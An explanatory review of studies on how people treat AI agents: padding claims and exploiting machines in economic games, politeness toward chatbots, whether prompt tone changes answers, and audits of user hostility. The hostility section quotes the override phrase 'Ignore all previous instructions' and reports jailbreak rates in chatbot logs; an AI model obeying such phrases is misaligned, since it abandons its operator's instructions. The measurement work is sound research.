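# How people treat AI agents: courtesy, honesty and restraint toward machines, and what this means for design

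## What does it mean to relax a social norm toward a machine?

People follow social norms in most of their dealings with one another. These norms are shared expectations about how people should behave, upheld by conscience, reputation or the reactions of others. AI agents are AI systems that take actions, such as replying, bargaining, paying or using software, rather than only giving information. They now do many jobs in which customers used to deal with a person. Since the 1990s, researchers in psychology, economics and computer science have asked whether people still follow these norms when the other party is a machine.

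In *No one is watching*, Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026) gave 94 people in Britain a story about a traveller named Sam, whose airline had lost a suitcase holding about £500 worth of belongings. The airline would pay up to £1,500 without proof of the contents. In one version, a company employee handled the claim, and in the other, an AI did. Participants guessed that Sam would ask for an average of £726 with the employee and £807 with the AI.

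Readers expected Sam to pad the claim by £307 with the AI and by £226 with a person, a difference of about £81. People relax a norm toward a machine when they hold themselves to a lower standard than they would with a human in the same position, and the £81 measures how far readers expected Sam to do so. The human comparison is essential because people often break norms with each other too. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites experiments by Gneezy and colleagues in which up to 47% of participants lied for gain, depending on how they had to report. A count of lies told to chatbots can't show that people relax the norm for them unless there is a matching count for human clerks.

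The norms at issue are courtesy, honesty and restraint in taking advantage of others. Courtesy concerns how people address each other, including greeting and thanking others and not insulting or threatening them. Honesty concerns what people lead others to believe, for instance about the contents of a suitcase. Restraint means not exploiting someone who has trusted or cooperated with you, even when you would gain from it. A single act can breach more than one of these norms. In another scenario from Espartel and colleagues, a customer buys a £1,000 laptop with a 10% voucher, customer service mistakenly takes off 30%, and the customer can report the £200 error or say nothing. A customer who says nothing does not lie, but leaves a false belief uncorrected and profits from it.

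What people owe each other also depends on their roles. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who tells a chatbot about feeling lonely and depressed, and a chatbot that replies by changing the subject. That reply would look like sticking to the job if the chatbot were a maths tutor, but like a malfunction if it were a mental health screener. Roles also affect what the user owes the chatbot, so a refund chatbot should be compared with a refund clerk rather than a friend or a search engine. Some norms also lose their point when a machine takes over the role. Earp and colleagues note that AI systems do not tire. A customer who would never ring a clerk at home at three in the morning may therefore message a chatbot at that hour, because the norm protects the clerk's rest and a chatbot needs none.

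### The human-or-machine label

The basic experiment in this field keeps the task the same and changes what participants believe about their partner. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful version. The researchers told one group that the other participant was also online and "is reading the same instructions as you". They told the other group that their partner was an AI "being developed to be sensitive to outcomes of its decisions" much as humans are. Both groups played the same game and took the same comprehension test. People paired with humans sometimes had to wait for a partner to arrive, so the researchers made half of those paired with the AI wait ten seconds.

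To match the partners' behaviour too, the researchers first recorded how often people cooperated with each other, then had the "AI" choose at random, cooperating with that same probability. Each participant met only one type of partner, and the groups being compared were recruited in the same way, so any difference in how they behaved should come from the label.

Labelling a partner as a human or a machine can change both what participants expect it to do and whom they think they are hurting. Taking points from another participant costs a real person money, while taking them from a program may cost nobody anything. Experiments can separate some of these effects. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which participants played with a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which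 it was. This design separates the effect of what a machine does from the effect of what people believe it is. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) instead varies the label independently of the partner's strategy, which is to always cooperate, never cooperate, or copy the other side. In that group setting, behaviour predicted cooperation and the label did not.

*Chatbots in Disguise* reports two laboratory experiments on food-delivery complaints, in which participants dealt with a chatbot, a ChatGPT-based agent, a human, or an agent whose identity was hidden. Only the hidden-identity group showed significant strategic behaviour. The luggage story therefore does not generalise to every complaints desk, since customers do not always try to game an openly declared chatbot.

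### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust game

Courtesy and honesty are fairly easy to observe directly. Restraint is harder, and researchers mostly study it with two short games played for money.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each cell below lists the row player's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
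|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| **Player defects** | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

Suppose a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating then earns 70*p* points on average, and defecting earns 100*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 70*p* + 30. Defecting therefore earns 30 points more on average whatever the player believes, but if both players defect, each gets 30 points instead of the 70 they could have had. This is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but both do better if both cooperate. Karpus and colleagues give the example of two cars meeting where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. If both slow down, both get through. Each driver would rather push on while the other brakes, but if both push on, both have to stop.

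Real people often cooperate anyway. In the original American study, *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), 49% of those facing another human cooperated. Players who defect because they expect their partner to defect may be protecting themselves, while those who defect despite expecting cooperation are exploiting their partner. To distinguish the two, researchers also ask players to predict their partner's move. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) found that 70.5% of defections against humans came from players who expected their partner to defect, and 29.5% were exploitation. A raw cooperation rate doesn't separate these motives, which matters for machines because an agent that people distrust needs a different remedy from one that they trust and exploit.

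The Trust game removes the ambiguity by having the players move in turn. The first player can either end the game, giving both players 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. For a first player who cares only about points, trusting is the better choice if the chance of a fair return is above 30/70, or about 43%. The second player chooses after the first has already taken the risk, so fear of betrayal cannot excuse a selfish choice. They only have to decide whether to give up 30 points so that the other gets 70. In the 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues, 74% of first players trusted a human partner and 75% of second players returned that trust.

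Two terms describe how people play these games with machines. The machine penalty is how much less people cooperate with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human. Algorithm exploitation is a narrower term for when people expect a machine to cooperate and take selfish advantage of it more than they would of a person. The second player's choice in the Trust game is the clearest measure of algorithm exploitation.

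### Why results differ from study to study

Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from researchers measuring different things. For example, some studies have people play a game once, while others have them play repeatedly. Karpus and colleagues chose single games with strangers because nobody can retaliate afterwards, so a person who cooperates does it out of fairness, guilt or habit rather than for future profit.

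Cooperation can be profitable when the game is repeated. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first betrayal and defects in every round after that (a strategy called grim trigger), and that after each round there is a probability *δ* of another. Steady cooperation earns 70/(1 − *δ*) on average over the whole game. Defecting from the start earns 100 once and 30 in each later round, or 100 + 30*δ*/(1 − *δ*) on average. Cooperation is at least as good when *δ* reaches (100 − 70)/(100 − 30), again about 43%. Above that point, a wholly selfish player has reason to cooperate with such a partner, human or not. People who cooperate with a machine over many rounds may therefore be acting out of self-interest, and those who defect may only have noticed that the machine never retaliates.

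It also matters what the machine can do. A language model, unlike a weighted coin, can propose a deal or make a promise. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. People who could not talk to the model cooperated in 49% of rounds, while those who had one chat with it before each game cooperated in 84%. The model almost always cooperated in the first round, with or without a chat, so the change in opening moves came from the people. Anwar and Georgalos think talking helped mainly by letting the two sides settle on cooperation.

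The 49% does not show that people cooperate less with a machine than with a human, because the experiment had no silent games between humans for comparison. In the games with chat before every round, which did have a human comparison, people cooperated with the model at least as much as with each other. Older findings can mislead in the opposite direction. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews the idea that people treat computers as social actors. That idea grew out of work on much simpler machines, and it does not automatically apply to a fluent agent that bargains.

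People don't always do what they say they would. In the luggage study, readers guessed what a fictional traveller would do, which may draw franker answers than a question about themselves but doesn't measure their own intentions or conduct. In the laptop scenario, Espartel and colleagues asked people how likely they themselves were to keep the £200. The average on a seven-point scale was 5.41 with a chatbot and 4.74 with an employee. In a later study, they asked 196 people to choose between keeping the money and reporting the mistake, and the difference between chatbot and employee was not significant. They call this a behavioural measure, but the laptop was imaginary and nobody stood to gain or lose £200. The result also doesn't show that the chatbot or employee label makes no difference, because they designed that study to test whether a reminder of being judged would change people's answers.

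Imagined encounters can exaggerate how differently people respond to humans and machines. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled experiments in which the human and the machine performed equally well. In imagined encounters, people's opinions of machines on qualities such as rapport and empathy were 0.71 standard deviations lower than their opinions of humans. In live encounters, they were 0.08 higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. People also treated machines worse overall in generosity and moral conduct, but Zhou and colleagues did not compare imagined with live encounters for these behaviours because the studies already agreed closely with one another.

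Paying people according to their choices avoids the problem of answers that have no consequences, but the stakes are usually small. In the American Trust game a point was worth two cents, so betraying a partner brought an extra 60 cents. The game doesn't show how people would treat an agent with a few thousand dollars at stake.

### Who can be harmed

A weighted coin loses nothing when somebody betrays it, and many people would say the same of a chatbot. The one who loses is usually a person behind the chatbot, most obviously the operator, which is the business or person who deploys an agent and on whose behalf it deals with users. The airline pays for belongings Sam never had, and the laptop shop is £200 short.

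An agent may also act for an individual. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), an AI made some players' moves for them, with the player's own earnings at stake. The people on the other side trusted and cooperated less than when a human decided. Payoffs fell by 3.5% in the Trust game and by 3.2% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust game, both roles earned less, including the people who had trusted less.

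Other customers and bystanders can suffer without ever dealing with the agent. RMIT Vietnam's *Generative AI and the rise of e-commerce deviant behaviour* describes buyers who send in fabricated photographs of damaged goods, collect a refund and keep the undamaged product. Among other remedies, it suggests that sellers limit their return policies, which would also restrict honest buyers. In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy, senior author of the 2021 study, warns that if no driver lets self-driving cars merge, those cars will cause traffic jams on the side roads.

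Relaxing a norm toward a machine may also affect the user. Earp and colleagues worry that dependence on AI companions, or unrealistic expectations learned from them, could carry over into dealings with people, an effect known as spillover. Philosophers also disagree about whether AI systems have moral status, meaning that people can owe them something for their own sake. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* (2026) argues that a care robot can itself be wronged.

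## Are people polite to machines?

In work that began in the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues claimed that people treat computers as social actors. They said people automatically apply the same social rules to computers as to each other, without believing that a computer is anything like a person. They argued that for nearly all of human history only living creatures, mostly other people, produced rich social behaviour, so the brain didn't evolve a separate way of responding to praise or a question from a machine. If that is right, familiarity with computers shouldn't weaken the effect.

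Politeness offered a way to test the claim. People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether 30 Stanford students who used computers every day would tell a computer the same white lie. A computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, supposedly chosen to suit what the student already knew, though everyone saw the same facts. After a 12-question test, it showed every student a score of eight out of twelve, along with praise for its own teaching. The computer had no face or voice, and its text never used the word "I".

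Finally, the students rated the session on 21 adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly". Ten did so on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. The first group gave the kindest ratings, averaging 5.6 against 4.5 on the other computer. Their answers also varied less, which the researchers took as a further sign of politeness because honest opinions tend to differ more.

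Nobody in the experiment had a human tutor, so it suggests that people show computers some courtesy, but not that they show them as much as they would a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) compared the two and found that participants deferred more to an interviewer presented as human than to a computer interviewer, and tried harder to engage or appease it. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, also challenged the idea that people talk to programs much as they talk to each other.

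### Repeating the experiment

Nearly thirty years after the first results appeared, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the procedure from the original scripts, without the paper form, with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The average rating was 5.7 whether participants gave it on the computer that had taught them or on the one next door. The original gap works out at roughly 1.6 standard deviations, and the new one was 0.03 in the opposite direction. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had earlier tested the idea with robots and also did not find the effect.

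Heyselaar thinks people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, few people had met a computer that taught or praised anyone. She points out that studies with a talking navigation system in 2005 and with Amazon's Alexa found social responses, while a study with robots in 2021 did not. But she also counts a text chatbot from 2003 as no longer new, when few people can have been used to chatbots, so she seems to have sorted technologies into new and old partly after the fact. A simpler possibility is that the original result was a fluke or an exaggeration, since it came from ten people per group. The replication can't show whether the effect faded or never existed.

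The effect could also have persisted without being detected. Heyselaar acknowledges that people now expect computers to share data, so her participants may have assumed that the first computer would have access to what they typed into the second, and been polite on both. Both of her averages are close to the polite figure from the original study, which fits this explanation, although ratings by Dutch students in 2022 and American students in the 1990s aren't really comparable.

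Researchers still disagree about whether the claim holds for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that it will, on the grounds that chatbots are still an emerging technology and give far more social cues than a desktop computer. *One size fits all?* is more sceptical. It tested social mindfulness, meaning small considerate choices such as leaving the next person a choice of items. People did not show robots the same consideration as they showed humans, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots.

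### Politeness over the course of a conversation

*Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) reports the largest experiment on courtesy toward conversational AI. In it, 1,684 people completed a series of text-based tasks with a conversational AI. The researchers scored politeness from linguistic markers in what participants wrote, such as thanks or softened requests. Their statistical models accounted for task order and differences between individuals.

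People became less polite to the AI as they went on. Their politeness recovered for a while when a second task began, which suggests that people treat a new task a little like a new meeting. Politeness also declined faster than in conversations between humans. But the human conversations came from an existing dataset, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to a human or an AI partner, so differences in the tasks or the people could explain some of the gap.

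The evidence on appearance is firmer because Lazebnik and colleagues assigned it at random. Participants saw no icon, a robot or a human face beside the AI's messages. Those who saw human-like avatars stayed polite for longer. Younger participants were less polite overall. Frequent AI users also seemed less polite before adjustment for other differences, but after it, daily use was associated with slightly more politeness. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that using AI every day makes people less polite.

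*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found a similar decline in records of real conversations, where the use of "please" rose steeply after the first message and then fell. Between people, by contrast, the first request is the most likely to include "please". The study suggests that users begin as if typing into a search engine, then write more as they would to a person once the chatbot replies. When users thanked the chatbot, they usually did so in their last message.

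### What users say and what they type

Most surveys find that a majority of users call themselves polite, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question and on who answers it. In Britain the figure is 70%, according to *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026). A 2026 poll of 2,000 American office workers who use AI, conducted by Talker Research for a training company, put it at 86%, with 27% saying please and thank you every time. That sample is unusual, since 60% of respondents described themselves as founders, executives or managers. The numbers were lower in a YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, which measured how many "regularly" say please or thank you. More than half did so only in the United Arab Emirates (55.5%), Mexico (54.1%) and India (50.2%), according to Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025).

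People who are not polite to AI mostly cite convenience. In Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants*, 20% said they skipped courtesies for efficiency, and 13% saw AI as no different from a kitchen appliance.

What people type looks much blunter. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorted 250,000 conversations by the user's tone:

| Tone | Share of conversations |
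|---|---|
| Blunt (terse commands, no softening) | 81.5% |
| Neutral | 11.6% |
| Polite | 5.6% |
| Rude (dismissive, hostile or demeaning) | 0.9% |
| Deferential | 0.4% |

*How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) found that 16.2% of prompts asking an AI to do something contained politeness markers in 2023, compared with 10.9% in 2025.

These figures contradict the surveys less than they seem to, because the surveys count people and the records count prompts or conversations. Suppose a user includes a courtesy in 10.9% of prompts, at random. The chance of at least one courtesy in twenty prompts is 1 − 0.891²⁰, or about 90%. That user could truthfully report saying please and thank you to AI, even though about 89% of their prompts would contain no courtesy. A conversation may also count as blunt even if it contains a stray "please".

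Claims to be polite every time are harder to reconcile with the records. If the 27% of office workers who made that claim were typical users and wrote an average number of prompts, at least 27% of prompts would contain a courtesy, well over twice the share in 2025. Either those workers are unusual or some of them remember being more polite than they were. Self-reports also seem to be unstable. The publisher Future surveyed more than 1,000 people in December 2024, and TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports that 71% of British users said they were polite to AI, up 11 points in three months, which is probably too fast a rise to reflect a real change in behaviour.

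Both the people using chatbots and the tasks they use them for changed between 2023 and 2025, so the fall in politeness over that period doesn't show that individual users grew ruder. Someone pasting in an error message has less reason to say please than someone asking for advice.

### Does a polite prompt get a better answer?

Some users have a practical reason for being polite or rude. An AI specialist at the company behind the office-worker poll argued that the most effective users say please because they have noticed that tone changes the response. Advice to be rude spread after Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones in *Mind Your Tone*. The model got 80.8% right with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones.

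Four percentage points on 50 questions is two questions. When Dobariya and Kumar ran the same questions on the same model again in February 2026, the averages over ten runs were 82.2% for very polite prompts and 82.6% for very rude ones. They also tried a larger set of 570 questions on four models, adding flattery and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you". Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in the fuller version of *Mind Your Tone*, report these percentages of correct answers:

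| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Threats lowered ChatGPT-5-nano's score by 11 points and slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Flattery lowered Flash Lite's score by about 10 points and ChatGPT-5-nano's by about 4 compared with neutral prompts, and barely affected the other two models. Even these patterns can disappear when the prompts change. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) gave the same models 570 questions from the same test, with newly worded insults and threats and an instruction to reason step by step. ChatGPT-5-nano now scored between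 86.2% and 87.0% in every tone, and did marginally better under threat than with a neutral request.

Other tests suggest that rudeness slightly worsens answers. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared GPT, Gemini and Llama models, and in 27 of 36 comparisons very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones. The differences were statistically significant only in humanities subjects, and none were significant for Gemini. In one philosophy comparison, neutral prompts beat very rude ones by 3.1 points, but they also beat very polite ones by 2.2. All these tests use multiple-choice questions, and many of the models are small or already old, so the results are weak evidence of how tone affects a current agent over a long piece of work.

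In ordinary use, insults go with worse results but may not cause them. The marketing firm Searchable analysed millions of messages from American users, and 葉 (2026) reports in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* that users solved their problem 24% of the time when they used insults and 35% of the time when they didn't. But more than half of the hostile messages followed a failure, such as a wrong answer or an ignored instruction, so this gap would appear even if swearing had no effect on the answers.

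Tone can also change the length of an answer, and longer answers cost more to produce. Kumar and Dobariya found differences of up to 44% between tones. However, their rude prompt included the words "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", so it's unclear how much of any saving came from rudeness rather than the request for a short answer. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found instead that impolite prompts produced about 14 extra tokens (the word fragments in which companies bill for AI text), which adds about 17 cents per thousand prompts. Courtesy also has a small cost when sent as a separate message, because a closing "thank you" makes the model run in full once more (*Small Talk, Big Impact*, 2026).

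Nothing here gives users a dependable reason to be polite or rude. A plain, clear request works about as well as anything else.

### Is a terse command impolite?

If plain requests work, the 81.5% of conversations that count as blunt may contain very little discourtesy. *How To Do Things With Prompts* argues this using the idea of "face", which in politeness theory means a person's wish for approval and for freedom from imposition. Telling someone to do something threatens their face, and adding "could you possibly" reduces that threat. On this view, a chatbot has no face to threaten, so the softening serves no purpose, and the courtesies that remain are habits carried over from dealing with people.

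The same reasoning makes it acceptable to message a chatbot at three in the morning. It is persuasive when a user asks a chatbot to convert a table or fix a line of code. Bare commands are often acceptable between people too, as when a surgeon asks for a scalpel, and nobody thinks it rude to type two words into a search engine. So if people's demands to a partner labelled AI are only shorter, the finding that they write more demandingly is weak evidence that they relax the norm of politeness. It is stronger evidence if the demands are also contemptuous.

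The argument is less convincing as an explanation of why people are sometimes polite to machines. Lazebnik and colleagues found that people stayed polite to a chatbot for longer when it had a picture of a human face, even though the picture gave it no feelings to hurt. At least some courtesy seems to depend on how human the other party looks, whatever the user believes about it. The argument also assumes that the user knows there is nobody at the other end. In customer service, a person may take over from the chatbot or read the conversation later, and a curt message can still threaten that person's face.

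A curt request such as "shorter" saves the user time, but adding an insult, as in "shorter, you idiot", takes extra effort. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, fewer than one conversation in a hundred counted as rude.

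## How often do people insult, threaten or attack machines?

Rudeness to chatbots is uncommon, but the rate depends on what researchers count. Directed hostility means insults, threats or harassment aimed at the machine itself, such as "You're useless." It doesn't include a request for a racist joke, which is offensive but not aimed at the chatbot, or a message telling a chatbot to ignore its rules, which may be polite.

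Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, tried to separate these in 777,453 English conversations containing about 1.5 million user messages. The conversations took place between April and August 2023 with 25 language models, either on a demonstration page for the chatbot Vicuna or on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers. Many users came to test the models, and testers often try to make a model break its rules. The models are also more than three years old. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often people abuse today's assistants, but they are useful for studying when hostility occurs.

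Zeng and colleagues checked every message with two detectors. The first looked for listed phrases in eight categories, including profanity, insults, threats, sexual coercion and jailbreaks, which are attempts to override a model's rules. The second was OpenAI's moderation filter, which labels text as harassing, hateful, sexual or violent, regardless of whom it targets.

The phrase list flagged 31,755 messages and the filter's harassment and hate labels flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 messages appear in both groups. This overlap is small, though larger than the roughly 350 messages expected by chance if the two detectors were unrelated. The filter passes "Ignore all previous instructions" because it contains nothing toxic. It flags a request for a racist story, which the phrase list misses because it only covers phrases that people use to attack a chatbot. In a sample of 223 messages that only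 the filter had flagged for harassment or hate, 8.1% were hostile to the assistant. Most of the others were requests for toxic text about somebody else.

### From 5% to 0.9%

At least one detector flagged 4.96% of messages. That figure includes every message the filter labelled sexual or violent, whether or not it concerned the assistant. The phrase list and the filter's harassment and hate labels together flagged 3.00%.

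Many of the remaining flags are false alarms, because a phrase list can't tell an insult from a line of dialogue in a story. Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge samples of the flagged messages, then scaled down each group by the share that was genuine. The calculation works out roughly like this:

| Flagged by | Messages | Share genuine | Estimated genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,260 |
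| Harassment and hate labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,070 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,130 |
| Total | 44,999 | | about 13,500 |

That is 0.90% of all messages, and it still overstates hostility directed at the model. After the same correction, the most common categories are jailbreaks, at 0.35% of messages, and sexual coercion, at 0.32%. Sexual coercion here mostly means pressing the model to write explicit material. Many people pasted in the same jailbreaks, so the 6,403 flagged jailbreaks contain only 2,199 different texts.

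Multiplying each remaining category's rate by its accuracy suggests that about 0.13% of messages contained profanity, insults or threats aimed at the assistant. Messages that only the filter caught add about 0.07%, which brings the total to roughly one message in 500, even among people who were testing the models.

One of the researchers also read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four. If that were typical, mistreatment in the broad sense would be many times more common than 0.90%, but 29 messages from one part of the dataset are far too few to show this. All four messages pressured the model to role-play or produce forbidden content. None was an insult or a threat, so the estimate for directed hostility may be more reliable.

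The audit's 0.90% is a share of messages and includes polite jailbreaks. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* happens to report the same figure for rudeness, but as a share of whole conversations and based only on tone.

### Which models attract hostility, and when

Some models received hostile messages far more often than others. Among the 24 models with at least 2,000 conversations, the filter flagged a user for harassment or hate in anywhere from 0.54% of conversations (Claude 1) to 7.21% (FastChat-T5, a small open model).

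To check whether models had provoked the flagged messages, Zeng and colleagues separated people's opening messages from their later ones. An opening message comes before the model has replied, so nothing the model did in that conversation can have provoked it. The share of opening messages with a flag ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, a much wider spread than the 0.34% to 2.26% for later messages. Removing repeated opening messages narrowed the spread but left a fifteenfold difference. Most of the variation between models therefore seems to come from which users they attract, because people who want a model to write something vile choose one they expect to comply.

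Alternatively, the same people may have sent different messages to different models. The records don't show which visitors chose their model and which were given one at random, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The thirteenfold figure is also a poor measure of insults, because the filter's harassment and hate labels mostly catch requests for toxic text. By the audit's estimates, only about 13% of the messages flagged under these labels were hostile to the assistant.

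Different kinds of mistreatment also appeared at different points in a conversation. The phrase list flagged jailbreaks and other pressure on the model in 1.14% of first messages, 0.53% of second messages and 0.74% of twelfth messages. This pattern would fit people arriving with a jailbreak ready to paste. Profanity, insults and threats were most common late in the conversation, rising from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages.

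In conversations that lasted at least twelve messages, the rate of flags for profanity, insults and threats rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. This compares the same conversations at both points, so angry users staying longer would not explain the rise. These figures aren't corrected for false alarms, and only about one in seven flags was genuine. The real increase could be smaller if long conversations contain more fiction and role-play, which often set off false alarms.

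Growing frustration is still a plausible explanation, since more than half of the hostile messages that Searchable analysed followed a failure.

### Hostility after an apology

The audit's most surprising result is that users' messages were flagged as hostile more often after the model apologized. The phrase list flagged 3.16% of messages sent right after an apology, compared with 1.66% of those sent after other replies. The filter makes different mistakes from the phrase list, but it also applied its harassment and hate labels more often after an apology (1.73%, compared with 0.64% otherwise). Zeng and colleagues found the association in 20 of the 23 models they could test, although it was statistically significant in only 13.

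This association does not show that apologies make people hostile, because models tend to apologise when something has gone wrong, and a user who has just received a useless answer may swear whether or not the model says sorry. In a sample of genuine apologies, 57% came with a refusal or without a real answer. The association remained when the researchers left out replies that their software had marked as refusals, but wrong answers would still have been in the data.

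Some users were already hostile before the apology. The odds that the phrase list would flag the next message were 56% higher after an apology, controlling for other features of the conversation. The increase fell to 25% when the analysis also controlled for whether the user's previous message was hostile.

Part of the link comes from the phrase list, which counts "stop apologizing" as demanding speech, and people seldom write that unless the model has just apologised. This can't explain the whole result, because the association became slightly stronger when Zeng and colleagues left out demanding speech and the other least reliable categories. The categories they kept consist mostly of jailbreaks and sexual coercion, so much of what follows an apology may be another attempt to get material the model has just refused to write, rather than an insult.

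Across models, the relationship runs the other way. Models that apologised more often received less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47. An invented example shows how both patterns can be true:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that contain an apology | 20% | 5% |
| Hostile messages after an apology | 2% | 4% |
| Hostile messages after other replies | 1% | 2% |
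| Hostile messages overall | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Users of both models are twice as likely to be hostile after an apology, yet the model that apologises more gets less hostility overall. This is probably because the training that made some of the 2023 models more apologetic also made them less frustrating, and perhaps attracted calmer users. With only 24 models in the sample, the true correlation could easily be stronger or much weaker than the measured one.

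Testing whether apologies themselves provoke people would require an experiment that gives all users the same bad answer but adds an apology for some users, chosen at random. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a model that has just apologised without fixing the problem should improve its answer instead of apologising again. This is sensible advice even if apologies cause no hostility.

### Older chatbots and everyday use

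People were abusing chatbots long before ChatGPT. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019) searched 600,000 conversations with American customers for abusive keywords and found abuse in about 5%, most of it sexually explicit. The paper cites earlier estimates of 11% and 30%.

These higher rates aren't directly comparable with the 0.90% in the newer audit, because they count conversations rather than messages and the 5% comes from a keyword search. The closest equivalent in the audit is the 6.82% of conversations that contained at least one flag before correcting for false alarms. False alarms may have been rarer with the older chatbots, since people had less reason to paste in stories or code. The numbers therefore don't show whether abuse has become more or less common.

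Much of the early abuse resembled the sexual harassment of women. Cercas Curry and Rieser sorted it using the Linguistic Society of America's definition of sexual harassment, and their categories include questions about the chatbot's sexuality, sexualised insults such as "whore", and demands for sex. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), in *ConvAbuse*, later collected conversations with three systems, two of which had a female name or voice. One system chatted about anything, one imitated a psychotherapist as a version of the 1960s program ELIZA, and one carried out tasks. Because the systems did such different jobs, comparing them can't show whether a female voice attracts more abuse, or only abuse of a more sexual kind. Testing that would require giving the same assistant a male or female voice at random.

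None of these records includes a matching count of abuse toward human staff. But one case suggests that some people feel freer to insult others when they think they are talking to a machine. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes Chorus, a chat service in which human workers wrote the replies. One user sent the workers sexual content, hate speech and descriptions of criminal threats over nearly three sessions, apparently thinking that Chorus was a machine-learning system. After realising that people were answering, the user apologised and behaved normally from then on. This discovery is the obvious explanation for the change, since the user and the service stayed the same, but the case involves only one user.

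Everyday conversations are harder to study because they are private. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on the full ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates, a total of 10,536 messages over an academic year. The study is mostly about how students learn to work with the model, including alternatives to swearing at it when it gives a bad answer, such as rephrasing the request, adding context or starting again. It does not measure how common insults are, and students with embarrassing histories may not have volunteered.

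Even people with a record of online abuse can be civil to a chatbot. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports 553 conversations between chatbots and people who had posted toxic comments. The chatbots talked to them about how they behaved online, which might have annoyed them. Some participants tried to manipulate or demean the chatbots, but many found the chatbots' suggestions helpful and thanked them. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) examines whether an assistant that meets sustained abuse should carry on, pause or end the conversation.

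### Attacks on robots and driverless cars

People also physically abuse machines in public places. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brscic et al., 2015) describes children in a Japanese shopping centre repeatedly blocking a robot's path. Some called it names, and a few kicked or punched it.

The researchers responded by programming the robot to leave before abuse started. They built a statistical model of when abuse was likely, based on how long children had been with the robot, how crowded the area was and whether any taller people, presumably adults, were nearby. The robot combined this with a simulation of how the people around it would move. When the predicted risk was high, it headed for a busier area or a taller person. Children abused the robot less when it used this system in the shopping centre. However, the system didn't change how children thought about the robot,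 and a robot that leaves whenever children gather can't do much for them.

More recent attacks have targeted the small wheeled robots that deliver takeaway meals along American pavements. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd in Los Angeles surrounding and pounding one, and a man in Miami trying to throw another off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement. Their video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", had nearly 2.5 million views.

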